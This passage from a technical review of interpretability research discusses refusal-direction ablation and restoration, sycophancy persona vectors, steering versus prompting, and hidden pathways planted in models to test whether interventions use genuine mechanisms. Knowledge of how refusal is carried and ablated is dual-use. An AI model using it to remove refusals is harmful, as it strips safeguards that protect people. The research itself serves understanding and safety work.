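Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also tested the refusal direction in Qwen, with a result that looks much better for a single direction. They measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of 64 harmful prompts, just before the first word of the reply. The average was 4.943 in normal runs and −9.734 after an artificial ablation. When they restored only the refusal coordinate to its normal values, at one layer and at every token of the prompt, the average rose to 4.099. The recovery was

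(4.099 + 9.734) / (4.943 + 9.734) = 94.2%

with a 95% confidence interval from 90.7% to 97.6%.

Restoring the complete state returned the log-odds to exactly 4.943. Here the restoration covered the whole prompt, and the log-odds were measured at its last token, so later layers had no other input. This fits the explanation of the missing fifth in the sycophancy experiment, where the prompt's activations were left unchanged.

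The 94.2% for refusal and the 29.73% for sycophancy are not directly comparable, because the two experiments varied different things. They therefore don't show that refusal runs through a single direction while sycophancy doesn't. In the sycophancy experiment, the runs differed in their instructions and in everything those instructions changed inside the model. Both runs in the refusal experiment had the same prompt, and they differed because of the ablation. The researchers aimed that ablation at connections that help produce the refusal coordinate, so it was likely to damage the coordinate more than anything else.

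A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model's refusal signal is z + w, where z is the refusal coordinate and w is something else. Both are 4 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. An ablation aimed at z lowers z to −4 and w only to 3.5, so the signal falls from 8 to −0.5. Restoring z raises the signal to 7.5, which recovers 8 of the 8.5 lost, or 94%. But copying z from the harmful request into the harmless one would raise the signal from 0 to 4, only half of the natural difference. Restoring a coordinate can therefore recover 94% of the lost signal even if that coordinate carries only half of the prompt's effect.

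The two experiments also made opposite changes, one restoring a refusal coordinate in a damaged run and the other removing a sycophancy coordinate from an intact one. Such tests can give different results even within one system, as they do when either of two routes is enough to produce the behaviour. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu limit their claim to recovery after this particular ablation and do not say that all natural refusal lies along one dimension. To compare the two traits fairly, researchers could copy the coordinate from a harmful request into a matched harmless one and measure how much of the difference in refusal appears.

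### Measuring the prompt's effect at each token

These experiments all start with a direction and measure how much of a prompt's effect it carries. In May 2026, Heyman and Vandeputte started with the effect instead. They ran the model on the same reply with and without the instruction, then subtracted the activations without it from those with it to get a difference Δᵢ at each token i. Adding Δᵢ to the activations of the run without the instruction gives those of the run with it, so every instruction is a kind of steering by definition. This is informative about the model only if Δᵢ turns out to have a simple form.

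Ordinary steering, which adds the same vector αv everywhere, would match the prompt's effect under two assumptions:

- Δᵢ lies along the same direction v at every token, so that Δᵢ = cᵢv for some number cᵢ.
- Δᵢ is equally strong at every token, so that cᵢ is always the same number α.

The assumption of equal strength is false in the models Heyman and Vandeputte studied. When they instructed Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, the length of Δᵢ at layer 16 varied greatly from token to token. It was larger at sentence boundaries and where the reply could have turned more or less sycophantic. The instruction made almost no difference at many other tokens. They found similar variation for other traits and in other models.

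They also separated what the instruction adds at each layer from what has built up in earlier layers. To isolate one layer's addition, they gave the layer the activations from the prompted run but replaced those at the instruction's tokens with unprompted ones. Layers that added to many tokens alternated with layers that added almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the inventors of persona vectors had chosen to steer at the last layer with a large addition or the layer just after it. This supports persona vectors, because it suggests that they work best after the layers have added most of the instruction's influence.

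A constant vector can nevertheless reproduce a prompt's effect poorly. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the mismatch as the length of the difference between the prompt's effect and the steering effect, divided by the length of the prompt's effect. Without steering, the mismatch is 1. If the prompt's effect at some token is (0.5, 0) and steering adds (2, 0), the mismatch is 1.5/0.5 = 3, even though the direction is exactly right. In Llama 3.2 3B, methods that steered at a single layer had an average mismatch above 1 at that layer, which is worse than not steering. The average fell below 1 in later layers, which apparently undid some of the error.

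### Replacements that learn from prompts

Heyman and Vandeputte then dropped the assumption of equal strength and let the strength depend on the activation at each token:

h → h + α λ(h) v, where λ(h) = ReLU(w · h + b)

The steering strength at each token is computed from the model's activation h at that token, using the weights w. The parameters w, b and v were trained on replies in which an instruction had worked. One version of the training made the activations as close as possible to those of the prompted run, while another only made the prompted reply more probable. The results are called prompt steering replacements.

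The table shows how the versions trained to match activations performed on evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The scores are a judge model's ratings out of 100, averaged over the three traits. Stronger steering makes text less coherent, so each method uses a strength at which its replies are as coherent as the prompted ones. The first row gives ordinary persona vectors for comparison.

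| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Learned vector, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Learned vector, varying strength, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Learned vectors, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Learned vectors, varying strength, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
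| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength clearly helped at a single layer. With a vector at every layer, constant strength did about as well, although prompts do not act with constant strength. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model's later layers themselves move the contributions to suitable tokens. A good score in the bottom half of the table is therefore no evidence that a method copies how a prompt works.

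The replacements did worse on format instructions, such as requests to write in capitals, avoid commas or answer in JSON. Across 12 types of instruction, four models complied between 62% and 86% of the time when prompted. The replacement with varying strength at all layers, trained to match activations, produced compliance between 49% and 71% of the time, less than the prompt did in every model. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because a request for three sections includes a number that a vector for "sections" in general cannot supply.

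But when Heyman and Vandeputte left out the five types of instruction with such details, this version still did worse than the prompt in all four models. For several types, training had hardly reduced the mismatch in activations, which suggests that their effect doesn't lie along one direction per layer and that the other assumption fails for them too.

### Why imitation does not prove mediation

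A replacement that reproduces a prompt's effect shows that one kind of change to the activations is enough to produce the behaviour, but the prompt may produce it through another kind of change. With format instructions, for example, a replacement trained only to make the prompted replies more probable did better than the prompt in three of the four models when instructions with extra details were excluded. It followed the instructions well where the version that had to match the prompt's activations did poorly.

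Matching the activations is better evidence, but it can still mislead. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the all-layer replacement produced activations that, from layer 10 onwards, were closer to the prompt's than those produced by paraphrases of the prompt. But when Heyman and Vandeputte compared two all-layer replacements that both matched the prompt well, they found that the learned vectors at each layer were quite different.

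This is possible because contributions add up across layers. Suppose an instruction adds (2, 2) to the residual stream at one layer and (2, 2) again at the next, for a total of (4, 4). One replacement could add (4, 0) and then (0, 4), and another could add (0, 4) and then (4, 0). Both would reach the same total, but neither would match the instruction's direction at either layer. For understanding a particular layer, Heyman and Vandeputte instead recommend replacing the prompt's effect in that layer alone and leaving the prompt active everywhere else.

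A perfect match at one layer would come close to proving mediation. If a single direction accounted for all of Δᵢ at every token of the reply, nothing else would differ at those tokens, so the coordinate along that direction would have to carry all of the effect that passes through them at that layer. A near match does not show that the direction carries nearly all of the effect. Suppose Δ is (10, 1), and the later layers respond twenty times as strongly to the second number as to the first. The direction (1, 0) covers 99% of the squared length of Δ, but it carries only 10 of the 30 units of effect on the answer. To measure mediation, researchers have to remove the replacement's contribution from a prompted run and see how far the behaviour reverts.

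### When steering one token can match a prompt

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, worked out conditions under which steering reproduces a prompt's effect exactly, though only inside a single attention head. In the weighted average that a head computes, each earlier token j has a weight aⱼ, which depends on how well it matches a query from the token that the head is updating, and a value uⱼ, which is the information it supplies. The head's output is

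(a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Suppose the last token of a request has weight 1 and value 2, and the earlier tokens together have weight 4 and an average value of 1. An added prompt token has weight 3 and value 6. The output with the added token is (1 × 2 + 3 × 6 + 4 × 1)/8 = 3. Steering can produce the same output without the added token by giving the last token of the request the combined weight of both tokens, 1 + 3 = 4, and their weighted average value, (2 + 18)/4 = 5. The output is then (4 × 5 + 4 × 1)/8 = 3.

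Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable steering vector exists if some change to the token's activation would alter its weight but not its value. The proof assumes that all other activations stay fixed. It also leaves out normalisation and information about token order, both of which are features of real models.

The vector makes the steered output match the prompted output for one particular query, but every later token has its own query. If another query gave the added prompt token a weight of 1 instead of 3, the prompted output would be (2 + 6 + 4)/6 = 2. The steered output would stay at 3 if the other weights and the effect of the steering on them did not change. Zhu and Zhu describe a set of queries for which the two outputs still match, and show that the error outside this set grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. Adding more prompt tokens, or steering more tokens, tends to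 shrink the set. In their test on 100 examples in the open model OLMo 3 7B, the errors generally grew with the number of tokens, as expected.

A real layer has many heads, and one vector has to work for all of them. Zhu and Zhu give an example with two heads where each head has a vector that works for it, but no single vector works for both. They do not claim that steering and prompting are equivalent when a model writes freely. They also compared the vectors built for matching with ordinary differences between average activations. In OLMo 3 7B, the two kinds pointed in partly the same direction, a much weaker relation than the proof requires.

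The practical half of the study concerns prefix steering, which means steering only at the last token of the prompt and perhaps the next few tokens. Zhu and Zhu tried it on four models and five tasks, including positive sentiment, politeness and the format of a final answer. Steering one to five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less harm to the models' general abilities. It could even influence how a model presented its final answer to a mathematics problem after long reasoning.

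The effect of such a brief push might last because the push sets up an internal state that persists, or because it changes the first few words, which the model then reads as part of its context. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could do so by forcing the steered and unsteered runs to continue with the same words.

The sycophancy experiment used stored answers, so its figure of 29.73% leaves out any effect the coordinate has by changing the model's earlier words. In a long reply, a coordinate that helps produce an opening such as "You're right" might matter more than that figure implies. This would make no difference in the subtraction example, where the answer is a single token.

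### What each view may conclude

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu extracted the sycophancy direction from some questions, and replacing the state's coordinate along it removed nearly a third of the instruction's effect on others. The direction is therefore more than an empty name. But they compared the coordinate with everything else in the state, not with other single directions that distinguish the two instructions equally well, so it is still unclear whether "sycophancy" is the right name for the direction.

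Interventionists can say that the instruction makes Qwen more sycophantic partly by raising this coordinate, but they can't attribute the model's agreement to the rise alone, because most of the effect remained without it. They should also ask for the reverse swap, from the sycophantic run into the normal one. For refusal, they have good evidence of a cause but no estimate of how much it contributes to the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

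For those who see explanations as algorithms, the result is evidence against locating the stance variable in this coordinate alone. If the coordinate alone carried the stance, replacing it should have removed as much of the effect as replacing the complete state did, but it removed little more than a third as much. The stance algorithm could still be right, because the model might represent the stance along several directions. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu propose testing such groups of directions. Searching over larger groups would make spurious matches more likely, so it would need the checks on untrained models and natural runs.

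New mechanists can use the figures to decide what to investigate. An account of the instruction's effect should include the components that raise the coordinate, but it also needs to include whatever produces the larger share of the effect, which the rest of the state carries. It should also explain why, in the token-by-token measurements, the instruction acts strongly at some points in a reply and hardly at all at others.

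The Bayesian account depends least on whether the prompt acts through the direction. It assumes that the log-odds of a hypothesis depend linearly on the activation, and a prompt can raise them by moving the activation in many different directions. If M were also linear in the activation, the shares removed by replacing the coordinate alone and by replacing everything else would add up to the share removed by replacing the complete state. They added up to 78.24%, compared with 80.80% for the complete state. Because M compares two stored answers rather than two hypotheses about the assistant, this result only modestly supports the linearity assumption and does not support the claim that the model is drawing inferences.

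## What steering shows about a model's normal working

Most studies of concept directions steer a model without measuring how much of any prompt's effect passes through the direction. We then have to infer what happens in natural runs from the results of intervention. This inference calls for caution because steering in the sycophancy experiment had a far larger effect than the natural coordinate accounted for. Critics add that steering may create internal states that no prompt creates, that it may use a normally inactive pathway, and that a quite different vector might have worked just as well.

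### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost never equals an activation that any prompt could produce. They build on an earlier proof that two different prompts give a transformer different activations with probability 1.

For a steered run and any other prompt, let g be the squared distance between the steered activation and that prompt's natural activation. Once the texts are fixed, g depends only on the model's weights. If the network uses smooth functions such as GELU, g is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that random weights have probability 0 of landing on. For example, (θ − 2)² is zero only at θ = 2, and a number drawn from a bell curve has probability 0 of being exactly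 2. To rule out the first case, Mishra and colleagues need just one setting of the weights at which g is not zero, and they construct one for each kind of prompt pair. Since there are countably many prompts, the probability of matching any of them is also 0.

The proof assumes that the weights start out random and that training takes a finite number of steps. For a vector computed as a difference between two averages, it also assumes that the prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Chat prompts break this last condition because they begin and end with fixed formatting tokens. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, since whatever both sets share tends to cancel when one average is subtracted from the other. Another theorem shows that if a vector is built to force a match at one token, the two runs almost surely differ again at the next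 token.

Mishra and colleagues also ran experiments on three small chat models, using a refusal direction and an "evil" persona vector with ten prompts each. A search algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position, kept the one whose activation matched, and moved on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. The natural activations nearest to the steered ones mostly came from the original prompt, which produced unsteered behaviour.

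This search covers only prompts of the same length as the original, so it would miss a long preamble that put the model in the steered state. In a second test, the researchers preceded the request with up to 64 exchanges in which an assistant behaved as the steered model does. With 32 or 64 exchanges, the Llama model often behaved that way too, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no preamble.

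### Why exact reachability matters little

The theorem is about activations, not behaviour. As the second test shows, a prompt can lead to similar behaviour through different activations.

It is also very easy to make an activation unreachable. Prompts are finite strings of tokens, so they produce only countably many activations in a continuous space, and almost every other point is unreachable, however close it lies to a natural activation. A random nudge of length one billionth would make an activation unreachable, but we wouldn't expect it to change the model's answer. Patching a single coordinate presumably also makes it unreachable, because the result combines one prompt's coordinate with the rest of another prompt's activation. If only reachable states were informative, we would have to discard the mediation experiments along with the steering ones.

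Mishra and colleagues think their result also counts against the Bayesian account, in which steering and examples are two ways of shifting the same odds. But that account only requires the odds to match, not the activations. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers and the log-odds are their sum. Then (4, 0) and (0, 4) give the same odds, even if prompts can produce only one of them.

Distance from natural activations is more relevant, though how much it matters depends on the direction. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(z − 10), and the coordinate z stays between −4 and 4 under every prompt. Steering z from 3 to 3.7 leaves the neuron off, but steering it to 12 switches the neuron on, which no prompt does. Along a direction that later layers ignore, even a change of 100 would have no effect.

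Mishra and colleagues leave to future work the question of how close steered activations are to natural ones. By one measure, theirs were not far off, since they usually stayed closer to the original token's activation than to any other token's. But in one model that Heyman and Vandeputte measured, steering at a single layer left the activations there further from the prompted ones than they were without steering. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention commonly push activations away from their natural distribution. It distinguishes harmless divergence from "pernicious" divergence, which activates hidden circuits.

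### Activating a dormant direction

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains how patching can activate a normally inactive pathway while seeming to confirm a hypothesis. For example, a network might have two hidden units. The first copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but if it changed, twice its value would be added to the output. An input of 1 gives the activation (1, 0), and an input of 5 gives (5, 0).

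Now patch the coordinate along (1, 1)/√2 from the second run into the first. The coordinates are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds

(4/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (2, 2)

and the activation becomes (3, 2). The output rises by 4, although no input ever changes the second unit. Makelov and colleagues call the first unit's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. The patch uses the variation in the disconnected direction to push the dormant one, just as the spurious stance variable did in an earlier example.

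If a third unit copies the input and passes it to the output, the network outputs whatever number it receives. After the patch, the hidden activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. A researcher who looked only at outputs would wrongly conclude that the patched direction carries the input, when the third unit carries it and still has its old value of 1.

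Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave some milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had shown that heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that would make the model choose the wrong name when patched. They searched inside the MLP of layer 8, which seemed to play no significant part in the task, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A figure above 100% means the average preference was reversed.

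| Patched part | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all of its effect under the same checks. After replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, the researchers found an even more effective direction there.

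### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that nothing prevents natural activations from lying partly along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine direction can also have a disconnected part. Removing that part may then weaken a good explanation.

They illustrate this with the three-unit network, where Makelov and colleagues regard the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), as genuine. It splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the second part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction seems to fail the check.

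However, this result depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length one, as the patching formula requires, it moves the output all the way to 5. The same is true of the illusory direction, because its connected part also points along the output weights, (0, 2, 1). With only one output, the network is too simple for the check to separate good directions from bad ones.

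Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They interpret the MLP patches as failing to find any relevant structure, because the patches changed at most 4.2% of the answers in a model that gets 91.6% right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component is important if patching it removes half of the preference, even if the answer rarely changes.

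The comparison with the whole activation is more convincing than either side's argument about splitting directions. Replacing the MLP's entire activation with its value from the other prompt slightly increases the model's preference for the right name. The MLP's overall response to the names' positions therefore doesn't cause the difference between the two natural runs, whatever effect a direction inside the MLP can have.

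Persona vectors are less prone to this problem. A persona vector is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text, μA − μB. Both averages have the same coordinate along a dormant direction u, so u · (μA − μB) = 0 and the vector has no component along u. A direction found by searching for a large effect may have one. Persona vectors are protected only on texts like those used to extract them, and strong steering can still push a later neuron past its threshold.

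### Hidden pathways planted on purpose

Researchers cannot usually tell whether a successful intervention used the model's own mechanism. To make this possible, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt and became active only when an intervention pushed the model outside its normal range. Liu and Chen could then switch them off to see which successes depended on them. They tested about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, matching a verb to its subject and choosing between "he" and "she".

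Distance from natural activations was a poor sign that a steering success had used a planted pathway. Each measure's score was how often it ranked such a success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. Distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.20 and 0.62, mostly below 0.5. Activations from planted-pathway successes were often closer to natural ones than those from genuine successes, possibly because a planted pathway lets a small change in the activations alter the answer.

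Liu and Chen got better results with a test on later layers. They reran each intervention while holding later neurons within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway drove neurons outside those ranges. It did much worse, 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models, when all neurons stayed within their ranges and only the combination of their values was unnatural. Restricting the combinations as well helped in some models but not all.

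They then applied the range test to the original models, with no planted pathways. At most 0.8% of the successes with standard methods relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The figure was at most 0.2% for adding a difference between averages at up to five times its natural size. These results are encouraging for steering, but the same test detected at most 2.6% of planted pathways that used only unnatural combinations. It also covered only MLP neurons at the last token, in tasks much simpler than sycophancy.

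Directions found by optimisation deserve more suspicion. Liu and Chen searched for a direction that was effective on the pronoun task in a model with planted out-of-range pathways. Between 81% and 100% of that direction's successes came mainly from those pathways. In the original Qwen2.5-7B, which had no planted pathways, they forced the search to avoid the most obvious natural directions, and about 30% of the successes on verb agreement relied heavily on out-of-range neurons.

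### The route that steering takes

Even if steering works only through components the model normally uses, a prompt may work through different ones. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how refusal steering spreads through three open models. They ran each model on the same text with and without steering and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the difference in the predicted next word throughout the reply. About 10% of the connections in Gemma 2 2B, 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen 3 8B were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect, while the remaining connections recovered almost none.

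They also found which operations the steering depended on. They blocked its effect on attention weights, attention values (the information that heads pass on) and MLPs in turn, and measured how much less often steering changed whether the model refused.

| Blocked effect of steering | Average loss |
|---|---|
| On attention weights | 8.83% |
| On attention values | 64.00% |
| On attention values, direct contribution only | 47.00% |
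| On MLPs, direct contribution only | 45.17% |

Refusal steering therefore works mostly by changing what heads pass on, and hardly at all by changing where they look.

Attention weights may matter more when a prompt changes behaviour than they do under steering. Cheng and colleagues added the vector at every token, so attention heads did not have to move it between tokens. An instruction is present at only a few tokens, and attention has to carry its influence to the reply. The circuits also come from comparing steered with unsteered runs, not from comparing prompts. If researchers repeated the search on matched harmful and harmless requests without steering, they could measure how much the resulting circuit overlaps with the steering circuit.

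### Different vectors with the same effect

Cheng and colleagues obtained their vectors in three ways: by subtracting averages, by training a vector to make the desired replies more probable, and by training one to favour them over undesired replies. The vectors pointed in rather different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42. Yet in the two models compared, the circuits for any two vectors shared about 90% or more of the smaller circuit's connections. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others, whereas random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. A vector kept most of its effect even with 85% to 96% of its entries set to zero, depending on the model.

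*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a general reason why different vectors may steer alike. Let J be the matrix that describes how each logit responds to a small change in each number of the activation. Steering by αv then changes the logits by about αJv. If some vector n has no effect, so that Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v + n steers exactly as v does. Such vectors n form the null space of J. If the logits depend only on the first two of three numbers, for instance, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) are interchangeable.

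The algebra is correct, but it applies only if the null space contains a nonzero vector. A language model has far more logits than an activation has dimensions, so the null space may contain only zero. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that has no effect on any later component, and found none.

The paper estimates the null space from the directions in which activations varied across 200 prompts. It counts 57 to 63 such directions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But the activations of 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, however the model uses them. A direction in which they don't vary may also be dormant rather than disconnected, so steering along it could have a large effect.

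### Testing whether the vectors are equivalent

The paper tests the idea on five traits, including formality, sentiment and truthfulness, with steering vectors from 50 pairs of prompts. It adds a random vector at right angles to the steering vector and uses classifiers to score the replies. With ten random vectors per trait, the average difference from ordinary steering was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, both below the paper's 0.2 threshold for a negligible difference. However, the random vectors had length one, and a steering vector computed as an average difference between activations can be much longer. If the steering vector had length 10, adding a random vector would turn it by less than six degrees.

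Two vectors can also score alike because neither has much effect. The paper's tables compare steering vectors' classifier scores with one another, but the scores without steering appear only in a graph. Weak effects are a real possibility for sentiment in Llama, where the researchers compared the usual vector with the direction in which activations varied most. The two pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54), but their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. If the usual vector had a strong effect, the other vector's component along it would push sentiment the wrong way, and the rest of that vector would have to more than make up for this. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the sentiment score much.

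We can learn more from the logits, because the paper does compare them with no steering. The table shows how far the logits moved when the researchers applied the steering vector, and how far they moved when the researchers then added the second vector, which here was the same length.

| Model and trait | Steering | Added vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 |
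| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 |

Steering clearly changed the models' outputs, but so did the addition that was supposed to have no effect, and in Qwen by about as much. According to the paper, these extra changes are scattered across the vocabulary and do not push the trait either way. If so, the two vectors are equivalent only in their effect on the trait, and the null space does not explain that equivalence.

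The paper emphasises that the added vector moved the logits less than replacing the steering vector with a random one did. In Qwen, it moved them 0.67 to 0.73 times as much. Two unrelated vectors of equal length are √2 times that length apart, so a model equally sensitive in every direction would give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The Qwen result is therefore no evidence of a null space. The ratios in Llama, from 0.47 to 0.68, are all below 0.71, so a null space is more plausible there.

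Cheng and colleagues' vectors are better evidence that different vectors can steer a model in similar ways, because each had a large effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also supports this, since its vectors from seven types of prompt tended to work well or badly on the same behaviours.

If a vector n is inert, steering with v + n has the same effect as steering with v. This is not evidence against v as a cause, because v is still present in the sum, just as aspirin is still present when mixed with chalk. But it does mean that successful steering cannot show which part of a vector is active, so the name of the whole vector may describe a part that does nothing.

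The inert part also matters more in patching than in steering. Suppose later layers read only the first number of an activation. Steering by (2, 0) and by (2, 2) then has the same effect. Now suppose two prompts give the activations (0, 0) and (0, 4). Patching along (1, 0) changes nothing, whereas patching along (1, 1)/√2 adds (2, 2) to the first activation and changes the output. Patching along two vectors that are interchangeable for steering can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a coordinate carries a prompt's effect. The conclusion from (1, 1)/√2 is wrong here, for the reason Makelov and colleagues identified.

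### Controls for steering experiments

In the subtraction example, researchers should compute the direction from averages over natural runs instead of searching for the direction that changes the answer most. They should report how far steering moves the answer from its unsteered value, and compare this change with the effect of vectors of the same length computed from shuffled labels. The steering added at each token should be no larger than the difference between the agreeing and correcting prompts at that token. If the model answers 5 only when the steering is three times that size, the experiment shows how the model behaves in states that these prompts do not create.

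They should then repeat the steering while keeping later neurons within the ranges they have when a prompt alone produces the answer 5. If the answer changes back to 6, the steering probably relied on activity that doesn't occur without it, although the restriction itself may also have affected later layers. Another useful check is to patch the whole activation from one prompt's run into the other's. If that has no effect but patching only the direction does, the direction probably works by activating a dormant pathway.

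The most direct evidence would come from the connections that carry the steering. Researchers could run the agreeing prompt without steering and give only those connections the values they have under the correcting prompt. If the answer moves from 5 towards 6, and changing an equal number of random connections has little effect, the prompt and the steering vector act through at least some of the same connections. Researchers would still have to swap the coordinate between the two runs to measure its share of the prompt's effect.

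## How far the path has been traced when a prompt contains examples

Suppose a prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" and a model continues with "small". Nothing in the prompt mentions opposites, so the model has to get the task from the examples. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. It is easier to study than an instruction to be agreeable, because the answer is one word and is either right or wrong. Shuffling the answers ("hot: short, tall: cold, big:") also gives an obvious prompt to compare it with, one that keeps every word but removes the task.

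A full explanation would describe how the examples change the activation at the last colon, what that change consists of, and how later layers combine it with "big" to get "small".

### Heads that copy

Researchers first credited the ability to learn from examples in a prompt to induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises that token's score, so after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" it favours "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that such heads play a major role in learning from prompts generally, in large models as well as small ones. Part of the evidence was that when induction heads appeared during the training of small models, the models became much better at predicting the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and removing the heads reduced this advantage.

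Later work supports the claim that these heads continue patterns. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly simple arrangement of weights that produces an induction head in a two-layer transformer. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that silencing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Silencing the same number of other randomly chosen heads had little or no effect.

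But exact copying cannot produce "small". The word "big" has not occurred before, and "cold" and "short" followed the earlier colons, so a head that matched the colon would make one of those words more likely.

### A vector for the task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for attention heads that carry the task itself. They ran GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, on many prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the last token. Then, one head at a time, they patched these averages into runs on prompts whose example answers had been shuffled, and measured how much each patch raised the probability of the right answer.

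"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" takes the ten attention heads with the largest effects across all tasks and sums their average outputs for each task to get a function vector. The table shows accuracy on six tasks, including opposites and capital cities, before and after adding the task's vector at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With vector | No examples | With vector |
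|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test included only questions that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so 100% would mean that the vector fully replaces the examples. When Todd and colleagues instead added the average of the whole activation at the last token, GPT-J reached 79.5% with shuffled examples but only 9.5% without examples. The function vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to continue "The word X means", it produced the opposite of X 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it.

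Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) reached a similar conclusion in the same month in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. They take the activation at the last token of a prompt with examples and write it over the one at the last token of a prompt without them. They describe few-shot prompting as compressing the examples into this one vector, which then adjusts how the model handles the new word.

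### Which heads matter in larger models

Adding a vector shows that the vector is enough to produce the behaviour. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested whether models also need the heads it comes from. They removed heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks. They compared the effect of removing the 2% of heads with the strongest copying behaviour with that of removing the 2% that contributed most by Todd and colleagues' measure.

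The top induction heads and the top function-vector heads did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But heads in one group usually ranked around the top tenth on the other group's measure, so removing many induction heads also removes some heads that contribute to function vectors. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

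This revises the 2022 account but is consistent with its measurements. The models predict the 500th token better than the 50th, and in most of them, removing induction heads reduced this advantage more than removing function-vector heads did. Researchers had called both this advantage and accuracy on few-shot tasks "in-context learning", but they are different abilities.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through training in seven models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. They conjecture that the copying done by induction heads helps a model learn the more abstract method used by function-vector heads. To test this, someone would have to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector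 heads still develop.

### From the examples to the vector

Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (*Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, 2025) traced how the examples' influence reaches the last token in Gemma 2 2B. They cut links between positions in the prompt by replacing the information passed along each link with information from a prompt of random words. They started with a simple circuit in which each example's answer receives information from that example's input, and the last token receives information from all the answers and the new word.

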